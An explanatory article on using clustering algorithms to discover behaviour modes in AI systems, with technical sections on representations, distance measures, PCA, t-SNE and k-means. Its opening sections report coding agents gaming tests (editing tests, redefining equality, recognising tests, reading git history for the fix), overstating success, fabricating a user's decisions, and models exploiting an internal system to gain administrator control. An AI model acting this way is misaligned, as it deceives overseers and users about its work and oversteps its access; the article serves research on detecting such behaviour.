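# Clustering methods for discovering distinct behaviour modes in AI systems

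## What a behaviour mode is and what clustering does

Clustering methods are statistical methods that sort data points into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the data. The analyst does not supply labels or categories. Researchers use clustering to look for behaviour modes, the distinct ways in which an AI system acts or computes. They use it because a large model can develop behaviours that nobody has listed, and it produces far more records than anyone can read.

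A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write files and run programs to finish a software task. Suppose a developer gives one ten thousand tasks, each with automatic tests that the finished code has to pass. In most attempts the agent solves the task, but in a few it changes the tests until they pass. The score sheet shows a pass in both cases, and there is no rule to catch the changed tests because nobody at the company has thought of that behaviour.

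In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that the newest models were trying, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. To provoke this behaviour, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, then told the models to follow the specification. They counted every pass as cheating, since no honest solution could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set that drew on bug fixes in real software projects, and 2.9% in a set of short algorithmic problems.

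Those are rates for 2025 models on tasks with no honest way to pass. Rates in real work are much lower, at least for severe cases of related misbehaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research lab Transluce examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In the public part of the data, it found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their own work in 1.9% of sessions and of agents overstating their success in 1.8%.

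### Runs, actions, modes and clusters

A run is one complete attempt by a model or agent at a task, and its transcript is the written record. An action is one step within a run, usually a single tool call such as executing a command or writing a file. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, reports on 20,111 coding agents that were explicitly told not to modify or bypass the tests. Each agent could make up to 20 tool calls, for a total of at most about 400,000 actions. An automatic label marked a submission as accepted if the code passed the visible tests. When a test was faulty, an honest agent either failed it or stopped and reported it, so the label on its own would have counted honesty as failure.

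A behaviour mode is a recurring way in which a system acts or computes that differs in kind from its other ways. This excludes one-off runs and differences of degree, such as slightly longer answers on hard tasks. The definition is neutral, so running the tests before submitting work is as much a mode as editing them. Whether a mode counts as cheating is a separate question. The US standards institute NIST, for example, decides it by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

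Several modes can sit inside what looks like one behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues read the ImpossibleBench transcripts, they found four ways of cheating:

- editing the tests;
- redefining the comparison operator, so that any answer counts as equal to the expected one;
- making a function keep count of its own calls and change its answer accordingly;
- recognising the test and returning whatever it expects.

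On one set of tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in more than 14% of their cheating runs, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. The models' overall cheating rates were fairly close, so those rates alone would not have revealed this difference. The difference also affects the remedy, because making the test files read-only stops an agent from editing tests but doesn't prevent the other three methods.

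A cluster is a group of data points that an algorithm has put together. It may match a mode, but it may also be part of one, two modes combined, or an arbitrary slice of data that contains no modes.

### Discovery and detection

Detection starts from a category that somebody already has. The analyst writes a rule ("flag every run that changed a test file"), trains a classifier on labelled examples, or writes instructions for a language model that acts as judge. Discovery starts without the category. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025), a paper on errors in conversational AI, puts the division formally. The set of all error types is

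$$E = E^K \cup E^U, \qquad E^K \cap E^U = \emptyset,$$

where each known type in $E^K$ comes with a name and a definition, and $E^U$ holds the unknown types. Detection looks for cases of something in $E^K$. Discovery tries to move something out of $E^U$.

Transluce's measurement of real sessions is a careful example of detection. Staff first read individual sessions and chose two behaviours to study. They then wrote a detailed rubric for each, tried it on 100 random runs, rewrote it, and had a second model argue against every case that the first model had flagged as severe. Because the rubrics covered only those two behaviours, they would have missed a third kind of misconduct in the same sessions.

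One way to catch failures missing from a list is to add an open category. NIST gives its language-model reviewers a rubric of known cheating categories for each benchmark, plus a general "other". This helps only if the reviewer recognises an unfamiliar trick. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a case where the reviewer did not. Some agents on the benchmark SWE-bench had run `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, and found the fix they were supposed to write. The researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, which rated it as unsuspicious and described the command as "a routine investigation step". The judge recognised the problem once they gave it the report that explained the loophole. The case shows that a capable reviewer can miss an unlisted failure even when shown it directly. It covers only one action and one judge, so it yields no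 error rate, and the researchers do not claim that judges will stay unreliable.

Unlisted failures are often found by accident. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no falling evaluation score or jump in a training metric revealed the habit. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into it. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in that check, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. Months later the company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of the traffic. Further searching also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons,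 which a count of the word "goblin" would have missed.

Goblins are harmless, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a more serious case from a conference talk. The paper is an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. For over two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system, at first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. The company learned of it only when the activity crashed the system in early July 2026. We don't know whether clustering would have exposed either habit sooner, but a list of expected failures did not.

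Clustering gives analysts a procedure for finding behaviours they would otherwise notice only by luck. An algorithm groups the records, and an analyst reads a handful from each group and either names the group or dismisses it. Reading time grows with the number of groups instead of the number of runs. Hodoscope supports this kind of reading for agents' actions, and Anthropic's Clio supports it for chat conversations. Many of the groups are uninteresting. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method that clusters the links between training examples and changes in a model's responses, and its groups included formatting changes and wordiness alongside contaminated training data. The analyst still has to decide which groups are worrying. If a group is worth naming, the analyst can then write a rule or train a classifier to detect that behaviour.

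### Visible behaviour and internal activity

Clustering can be applied to a system's visible behaviour or to its internal activity. Visible behaviour consists of the system's outputs and actions, mostly text. Before an algorithm can compare texts, another model usually turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts lie close together. Internal activity consists of activations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer while it processes an input. Transcripts exist for almost any system, but collecting activations requires access to the network itself.

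Two runs can produce the same output through different internal processes. For example, a model may answer a sum correctly by working it out or by recalling a memorised answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows this with two toy networks of four units each, one a simple chain and the other with units that feed back into each other. In both, the output two steps later equals the input with probability 0.577616 from each of the 16 possible starting states, so no test of input against output can separate them. But they differ in the paper's measure of integration, which is zero whenever some cut through the connections doesn't change how the network evolves. It is 0.28 bits for the network with feedback and zero for the chain.

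Safety researchers care about this gap because a model might do something acceptable for abnormal reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests using a model's internals to flag such cases even when nobody can describe the reasons. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection, and it falls between the two approaches above. In the version described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), the defender has no description of the bad behaviour but has a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. The defender then checks whether a new output arises from the same mechanisms as the model's behaviour on those inputs. Clustering uses no trusted set, so it does not show which group is normal.

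Transcripts can also differ when the behaviour is the same. Two agents that search for a function definition in unrelated codebases may produce transcripts with hardly a word in common. A difference inside the network may also mean little. Researchers often try to explain a behaviour by isolating a circuit, the set of network components that produces it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that when the inputs vary, the search procedure can return circuits that differ in structure but do the same job and are interchangeable. The paper calls this "phantom specialization". Neither activations nor transcripts are conclusive on their own, so a mode that appears in both is better supported than a mode that appears in only one.

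### Clusters from data that have none

With k-means, the most widely used algorithm, the analyst chooses a number k and the algorithm places k centres to keep the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centre small. Each centre is the average of the points in its cluster. The algorithm does not check whether the data fall into groups.

Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures how thoroughly an agent checks its work, and ten thousand runs are spread evenly over that range. With k = 2, the best centres are at about 0.25 and 0.75, with the border at 0.5. Runs at 0.49 and 0.51 go into different clusters although they are nearly identical, while runs at 0.01 and 0.49 share one. Using two clusters instead of one reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by 75%, from 1/12 to 1/48. This reduction isn't evidence of two behaviour modes, because the scores contain no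 distinct groups. With k clusters the average is $1/(12k^2)$, so four clusters would reduce it further.

von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, ran into the same trouble in brain research, where analysts cluster recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) into "microstates". Two observations had seemed to show that the clusters were real. The centres came out in the same places each time, and a combined vote of several statistical criteria pointed to a definite number of clusters. The researchers applied the same treatment to four simulated systems whose states form one connected shape. In one of them the states lie on a smooth closed ring. The vote still recommended somewhere around 4 to 8 clusters, and the centres still landed in the same regions across 50 simulations. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and does not need k, returned a single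 cluster for every simulated system. It did the same for the real EEG data, a result that the researchers call preliminary.

Repeatable centres can come from the shape of the data alone. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) notes more broadly that many algorithms produce a clustering whether or not the data are "really" clustered. *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering* (2015) counts a gradual transition as an absence of clusters. If points run without a break from low on every variable to high on every variable, the two ends are too far apart to belong to one sensible cluster, but there is no gap at which to divide them.

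Agent behaviour probably contains both sorts. Editing a test file is close to all-or-nothing, while overstating success varies by degree, as the Transluce rubric shows. In an extreme case, an agent's question tool returned sixteen empty replies, and the agent invented the user's decision each time, then committed the list to the project as a record. In a milder case, an agent wrote "verified working" beside a menu link that it had good reason to expect but could not see. The rubric includes a "tough call" flag for such cases, where repeated judging would give different answers. An algorithm that sorted these sessions into "honest" and "overselling" would be imposing a boundary on a continuous range.

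Such a line can still be useful. Clothing sizes divide human bodies, which vary continuously, into small, medium and large, but this doesn't mean there are three kinds of people. Similarly, von Wegner and Hermann think microstate analysis could still serve as a convenient way to divide continuous activity into symbols. A cluster is a hypothesis that a mode exists, and treating it as more than that requires evidence from outside the clustering.

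### Five decisions behind every result

*Clustering - What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners are Doing Wrong* (2018) calls clustering an ill-defined problem because a data set does not by itself determine which grouping is correct. The result therefore depends heavily on five decisions that the analyst makes, sometimes without noticing.

The first step is to choose which runs to include, from which models and tasks, and whether each point represents a whole run or a single action. If a point averages over twenty actions, it may not show a single edit to a test file, and rare modes are especially easy to lose this way. The mix of tasks also matters. In Transluce's data, each model had worked on a different, non-random subset of sessions, so a cluster made up mostly of one model's runs might reflect that model's users more than the model itself.

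The analyst then needs a representation, which is the set of numbers that stands for each point. The raw text of an action contains so many names from its codebase that actions can group by project rather than by purpose. To address this in Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues had a language model first rewrite each action as a short generic description.

The third decision is the algorithm. k-means assigns every point to a cluster, while HDBSCAN may leave sparse points unassigned, so the same few test edits could be grouped into a large cluster by k-means and left out by HDBSCAN. The fourth decision is the starting point. k-means improves an initial guess step by step, and different guesses can lead to different groupings of the same data.

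The last choice is the number of clusters, k. With k = 2, the ten thousand coding runs might divide into long and short ones. With k = 50, the runs with test edits might form their own cluster, or they might stay mixed in with the honest runs as those split by programming language.

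## Turning activations and transcripts into points that can be compared

A clustering algorithm needs a table in which each row is a point and each column is a coordinate. Transcripts, however, are texts of different lengths, and a language model produces separate activations at every layer for every token (the word or piece of a word that it processes as one unit). The analyst must therefore decide what a row represents, which numbers go into it and how to measure the distance between two rows. These decisions limit which modes the algorithm can find.

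### What one point stands for

A point can represent a token, an answer, an action or a whole run. Averaging over a whole run can hide a single action, such as an edit to a test. If one of an agent's 20 actions lies 10 units from the others, it shifts the average by only half a unit, and ordinary differences between tasks may easily be larger. If each action is its own point, the edit can lie near other agents' test edits.

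Small units lose context. Deleting a file may be tidying up in one run and destroying evidence in another, yet the two actions can look identical on their own. Some modes are sequences, such as trying honestly, failing and then editing the tests, and only a longer unit can capture them. The choice of unit also affects how much each run counts. If each action is a point, a run with 200 actions counts ten times as much as a run with 20. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of mode to expect has good reason to cluster the same data using more than one unit size.

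### Layer, token and averaging

A model with 80 layers that reads a text of 500 tokens computes 40,000 activations, each with thousands of numbers. Analysts usually keep the activation from one layer and one token position. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, used the last token at layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind language model. The last token is a natural choice in this type of model because each activation can draw only on its own token and those before it, so only the last one reflects the whole text.

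The choice of layer made little difference to their results. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) got their best accuracy between 50% and 90% of the way through the network, and chose layer 24 of Mistral-7B. Both teams studied yes/no questions about short texts, so their layers may not suit the study of an agent's behaviour over a long run.

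Averaging over all tokens makes the point less dependent on the final word, but it dilutes brief events, just as averaging over actions does. It can also lead clustering to group texts by length rather than by behaviour. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes individual values that are enormous and occur at very few tokens. If one token has a value of 5,000 in some coordinate and the others are near zero, the average is about 50 in a text of 100 tokens and about 10 in a text of 500. Leaving those tokens out of the average avoids this effect of length.

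### Summarising text before embedding it

The main choice for transcripts is whether to embed the raw text or a summary of it. Generic summaries, like those in Hodoscope, help keep actions from grouping by project.

But summarising also limits what clustering can find. If the summariser writes "updated project files" for a test edit, no later step can recover the edit. The judge that called `git log` a routine step would probably have summarised it as one too, and the action would have been grouped with honest ones. Embedding models carry a similar risk. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) warns that a pretrained model passes its biases on to the data it converts.

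### Distance, and how a few coordinates can dominate it

The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points $x$ and $y$:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

For text embeddings, analysts often use cosine similarity, which compares directions:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of $x$. Cosine distance is one minus this value. The points (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, although they are about 20 units apart. If the analyst first rescales every point to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2(1-\cos(x,y))$, and the two measures rank all pairs in the same order.

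Euclidean distance squares each difference, so coordinates with a large spread count for much more than the rest. Switching one column from metres to millimetres multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by a million. Activations have no units, but their coordinates can differ in scale almost as much. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 999 others have a standard deviation of 1, the first accounts for about 91% of the average squared distance. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found an extreme case in one layer of XLNet, an older model. Distances computed without one particular coordinate explained none of the variation in the full distances, so Euclidean distance in that layer effectively measured that coordinate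 alone.

A single large coordinate can still dominate cosine similarity. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second coordinates, yet their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) shows that, in general, as a shared coordinate grows, the directions of two vectors converge whatever their other coordinates are. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports this effect in a comparison of how Google's Gemma models represent negation in four languages. Individual oversized coordinates had substantially inflated the similarity between languages, so the researchers set them to zero before comparing.

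Deleting a large coordinate can discard useful information. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) shows that some large coordinates in the last layer help the model predict frequent words. The common alternative is to standardise, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every coordinate equal weight, including those that contain only noise. A simple check is to cluster with and without the largest coordinates and see whether the groups change.

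### Reducing the number of dimensions with PCA

Activations and embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and in that many dimensions the distances between points tend to be nearly equal. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the coordinates with a smaller set. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Analysts preparing data with PCA often keep 10 to 100 of these directions, called components. No other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more of the variance.

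PCA can still discard much of the variance. de Bodt and colleagues applied it to 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, each embedded as 768 numbers, and the first two components held 6.6% of the variance. For a set of mouse brain cells, the figure was 49.1%. A high figure can be misleading, because PCA ranks directions by variance and a coordinate with unusually large values can dominate the ranking. *Model Internal Sleuthing* links the largest activations to layers where one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while models without such extremes needed hundreds of components.

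### What t-SNE and UMAP plots preserve and distort

To look at their data, analysts often use t-SNE or UMAP, two methods that draw many-dimensional points on a flat map. t-SNE first converts distances into the probability that point $j$ is a neighbour of point $i$:

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points in the original data. The method sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points on the map to make the neighbour probabilities there match the originals as closely as possible. UMAP works similarly but pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes its clusters tighter.

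Both methods are good at keeping neighbours together. When de Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets, t-SNE best preserved each point's ten nearest neighbours, and PCA was among the best at preserving overall distances.

The apparent size of a cluster is unreliable because $\sigma_i$ adapts to local density, so a tight group and a loose one can end up equally large on the map. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's target unchanged. It multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of the formula by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels.

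If points are 1 unit apart within two groups and 10 units apart between them, the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 to both squared distances makes the distances about 100.0 and 100.5. The groups are now barely distinct, but t-SNE can draw the same two clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to show that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak separation.

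They also show that t-SNE hides outliers, which matters to anyone looking for rare modes. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. Adding one point at the mean of 400 others, in 2,000 dimensions, destroyed a clear division into two groups on the t-SNE map, because the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but it drew much the same clusters for real cell data and for a copy with the separation nearly removed. Bergam and colleagues describe their UMAP experiments as preliminary.

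Earlier proofs show that t-SNE separates clusters that are compact and far enough apart, and its plots are useful for spotting things to investigate. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that practitioners commonly interpreted the distances between clusters, even on maps that do not preserve them. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running a clustering algorithm on a two-dimensional map because it will pick up the map's distortions. Some analysts instead use UMAP to reduce the data to 5 or 10 dimensions before clustering. The review calls the results promising but in need of further validation. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) clusters the original data first, draws each cluster separately and then arranges the drawings to reflect the distances between clusters.

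### Four runs, two possible groupings

Even with an accurate distance and no plotting errors, the clusters may not be the ones the analyst wants. For example, suppose four runs have two coordinates each. The first is 3 for a web task and −3 for a database task. The second is 1 for an honest run and −1 for a cheating one. The runs lie at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

With k = 2, grouping by task puts the centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Each run is 1 unit from its centre, so the total squared error is 4. Grouping by behaviour puts the centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each run is then 3 units away, and the total is 4 × 9 = 36. No other division into two groups does better than 4, so k-means, if it reaches the best solution, finds the task. Changing the representation changes the answer:

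| Representation | Error when grouped by task | Error when grouped by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 4 | 36 |
| First principal component only | 0 | 36 |
| Both coordinates standardised | 4 | 4 |
| First coordinate removed | 4 | 0 |

PCA makes the problem worse here because the first component is the task axis, which holds 90% of the variance. Standardising produces a tie. K-means finds the cheating only when the analyst removes the task coordinate.

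Real activations rarely have a separate "task" column that can be removed. If the analyst knows which task each run belongs to, subtracting each task's average from its runs has the same effect, since all four runs then lie at (0, 1) or (0, −1). For text, summaries that omit the subject matter can serve a similar purpose. Both methods require the analyst to know which difference to discard, and analysts looking for unknown behaviour modes often don't know this.

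### Finding "Banana" instead of the answer

Farquhar and colleagues showed the same effect in real language models in 2023. They were responding to a proposal by Burns and colleagues for finding out what a model knows without using labels. The proposal, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It then trains a small classifier, or probe, on the activations. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's outputs for the two texts, training minimises

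$$[p^+-(1-p^-)]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. Both terms are zero, the best possible score, if $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$, where $h$ is any yes/no property of the question, with value 1 or 0. This contradicts Burns and colleagues' argument that few features other than knowledge would fit this pattern. The proof doesn't show which property a probe will learn in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested that by experiment.

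In one experiment, researchers used film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. For every review they made two texts, one ending in "positive" and one in "negative", and recorded the model's activations for both. They standardised the two sets of activations separately to remove the effect of the final word, then subtracted one activation in each pair from the other. They ran k-means with k = 2 on the differences, alongside contrast-consistent search (CCS) and a method based on PCA, each with 50 random seeds. With ordinary prompts, all three methods recovered the sentiment of the reviews well.

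The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. k-means and PCA separated the prompts by the added word, and so did CCS from many of its starting points. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from an expert called Alice. All three methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations still contained the sentiment, since a classifier trained with labels could recover it. In the plots, sentiment appeared as a smaller division within each of the two groups defined by Alice's opinion, much like honesty within each task in the four-run example.

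The effect wasn't universal, since k-means still found the correct answers on a topic-classification task despite "Banana" and "Shed". T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant, and Alice had to state her opinion repeatedly before the methods picked it up. The researchers also note that the "Alice" clusters may simply reflect whether her word matches the one at the end of the prompt.

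In 2024, Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy similar to subtracting each task's average, except that the analyst doesn't need to know the tasks. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which largely cancelled out the difference between true and false. They then clustered these averages with HDBSCAN and standardised the data separately within each cluster. On reviews with random words added, accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.81 for the PCA-based method and from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS, compared with 0.94 for a classifier trained with labels. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the PCA-based method barely changed. Distractions generally had a weaker effect in their tests than in the 2023 work, and they could not reproduce one of the earlier experiments on any of three models.

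*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the underlying problem remains. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B received pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt also had a character agree with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political statements, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even though the task was to judge correctness. The tests covered prompts and linear probes, including PCA, but not k-means. K-means would probably have done no better, since it and PCA performed similarly throughout the 2023 experiments.

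A property can also be too weak to detect even when nothing has been added to compete with it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses a model to search for labels that are consistent and easy to predict from one another. The researchers tested it on pairs of poems, counting the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one without giving the method this rule. The method did no better than random guessing, because mentioning the sun was unrelated to how the model judged poems.

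## How the main clustering algorithms form groups

K-means, Gaussian mixtures, agglomerative clustering, spectral clustering and HDBSCAN use different definitions of a group, so they can divide the same points differently.

Suppose seven coding agents ran the tests 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30 times before submitting their work. Most people would see two tight groups of three and one stray value. Clustering algorithms differ here mainly in whether they give the 30 its own group, add it to the nearest group or leave it ungrouped.

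### k-means

K-means looks for the k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\lVert x_i-c_j\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a point and $c_j$ a centre. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, alternates two steps:

1. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can increase $J$, because assigning a point to its nearest centre minimises that point's squared distance, and moving a centre to the average of its points minimises their total squared distance to it. The algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change. It may stop at a local optimum, so the result can depend on the starting centres.

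With k = 2 and starting centres at 12 and 30, the six smaller numbers are assigned to the centre at 12, and the total squared error is 370. Moving that centre to their average, 6, cuts the error to 154, and the next round changes nothing. The result is {0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12} and {30}, which is the best division into two groups. With k = 3, the best division is {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11, 12} and {30}, with an error of 4.

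K-means merges the two obvious groups and gives 30 its own cluster because it squares distances when it measures error. Starting from the three-group answer, merging the two triples adds 150 to the error, while adding 30 to {10, 11, 12} adds 270.75.

The border between two k-means clusters lies halfway between their centres, whatever the clusters' sizes. If one group spreads from −10 to 10 and a tight one sits at 15, a border at 7.5 puts the wide group's points between 7.5 and 10 in the tight group's cluster. The clusters are also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a cluster's region stays inside it, so k-means tends to split a long curved group into pieces. The *Clustering* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, recommends k-means for groups of even size and for "flat geometry".

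### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture replaces each centre with a bell-shaped distribution, called a component. Each component $j$ has a mean $\mu_j$, a covariance $\Sigma_j$ that describes its width and tilt, and a weight $\pi_j$ for its share of the data. The model treats the data as draws from the combined density

$$p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j).$$

The analyst supplies the points and k. The output includes a soft membership for each point, which is the probability that it came from each component:

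$$r_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x_i\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\mathcal N(x_i\mid\mu_l,\Sigma_l)}.$$

Software fits the model by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates two steps much as Lloyd's algorithm does. The expectation step computes the memberships $r_{ij}$ from the current components. The maximisation step re-estimates every component from all the points, weighting each point by its membership in that component. For example, the new mean of component $j$ is $\mu_j=\sum_i r_{ij}x_i/\sum_i r_{ij}$. No round makes the data less probable under the model, but EM can stop at a local optimum, as Lloyd's algorithm can.

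Suppose a Gaussian mixture has two components with equal weights and means of 1 and 11. If both have a standard deviation of 5, the number 2 belongs 83% to the lower component and 17% to the upper one. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the upper component's share is practically zero. K-means is the limiting case in which all components are round and equally wide, and their width shrinks towards zero, so that each point belongs entirely to one component.

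The value 30 causes a problem. With three components that start at 1, 11 and 30 with a standard deviation of 1, one round of EM gives weights of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 and variances of 2/3, 2/3 and 0. A component with zero variance has infinite density at its single point, which makes the fit look infinitely good. Software usually prevents this by adding a small amount to every variance. Analysts should distrust components that contain almost no data points.

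Gaussian mixtures suit elliptical groups, including overlapping ones of different sizes. This flexibility requires estimating many values when the data has many dimensions. A full covariance matrix for activations with 768 coordinates has 295,296 separate values per component, far more than a small group of runs can determine. Analysts therefore reduce the number of dimensions first or restrict the shape of the covariance.

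A soft membership of 60% in a cluster means that it is uncertain whether the run came from that cluster. It doesn't mean that the run shows 60% of one behaviour and 40% of another.

### Agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters until one remains. The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at some height to get groups. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

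The analyst does have to define the distance between two clusters, known as the linkage. Four common linkages merge the seven numbers in the same order but at different heights:

| Linkage | Distance between two clusters | The two triples join at | 30 joins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Between their nearest points | 8 | 18 |
| Complete | Between their farthest points | 12 | 30 |
| Average | Mean over all pairs of points | 10 | 24 |
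| Ward | Increase in total squared error | 150 | 493.7 |

Cutting any of these trees into two or three groups reproduces the best k-means answers. Each tree also shows that {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} are separate groups that lie closer to each other than to 30, which neither k-means answer shows alone.

After a merger, the software can update its distances without going back to the original points. If clusters $A$ and $B$ merge, their distance to any other cluster $C$ is

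$$d(A\cup B,C)=\alpha_A d(A,C)+\alpha_B d(B,C)+\beta d(A,B)+\gamma\,|d(A,C)-d(B,C)|.$$

Lance and Williams published this formula in the 1960s, and *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) reports that the formula now covers about 20 algorithms. Single linkage uses $\alpha_A=\alpha_B=1/2$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=-1/2$. When the two triples merge, their single-linkage distances to 30 are 28 and 18, and the formula gives 14 + 9 − 5 = 18, the smaller of the two. Complete linkage changes only $\gamma$, to $+1/2$, which selects the larger distance.

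Single linkage can follow a long or curved group from neighbour to neighbour, but a few stray points between two groups can make it join them too early. Adding 4, 6 and 8 to the data makes the triples join at a distance of 2 instead of 8. Complete and Ward linkage favour compact groups. *Parallel Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering in Low Dimensions* (2025) notes that Ward linkage provably comes close to the k-means objective under certain assumptions. Ward linkage can still do worse than k-means because agglomerative clustering never undoes a merger, even if it later looks bad.

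### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering first turns the data into a graph, in which links join similar points, and looks for groups with few or weak links between them. The input is a set of similarities and a number k. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the basic version in these steps:

1. Build the graph, for instance by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. Let $w_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between points $i$ and $j$.
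2. Form the Laplacian matrix $L=D-W$, where $W$ holds the link strengths and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each point's total.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of $L$ with the k smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives one number to every point.
4. Use those k numbers as the point's new coordinates and run k-means on them.

The reason for the matrix is that, for any list $f$ with one number per point,

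$$f^{\top}Lf=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2.$$

This sum is small when strongly linked points have similar numbers, and the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the lists of numbers that make it smallest. If the graph consists of separate pieces, a list that is constant on each piece makes the sum zero, so all points in a piece get the same new coordinates and k-means can easily separate the pieces.

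For the seven numbers, the result of spectral clustering depends on how the links are drawn. If each number is linked to its two nearest neighbours and all links have equal strength, 30 is linked to 12 and 11, so the graph has two pieces, {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 30}. With k = 2, spectral clustering returns those pieces, although their squared error is 274.75, compared with 154 for the k-means grouping. A stricter rule keeps a link only if each point is among the other's two nearest neighbours. Since 30 is not among the two nearest neighbours of 12 or 11, it becomes a separate piece, and k = 3 gives the three expected groups.

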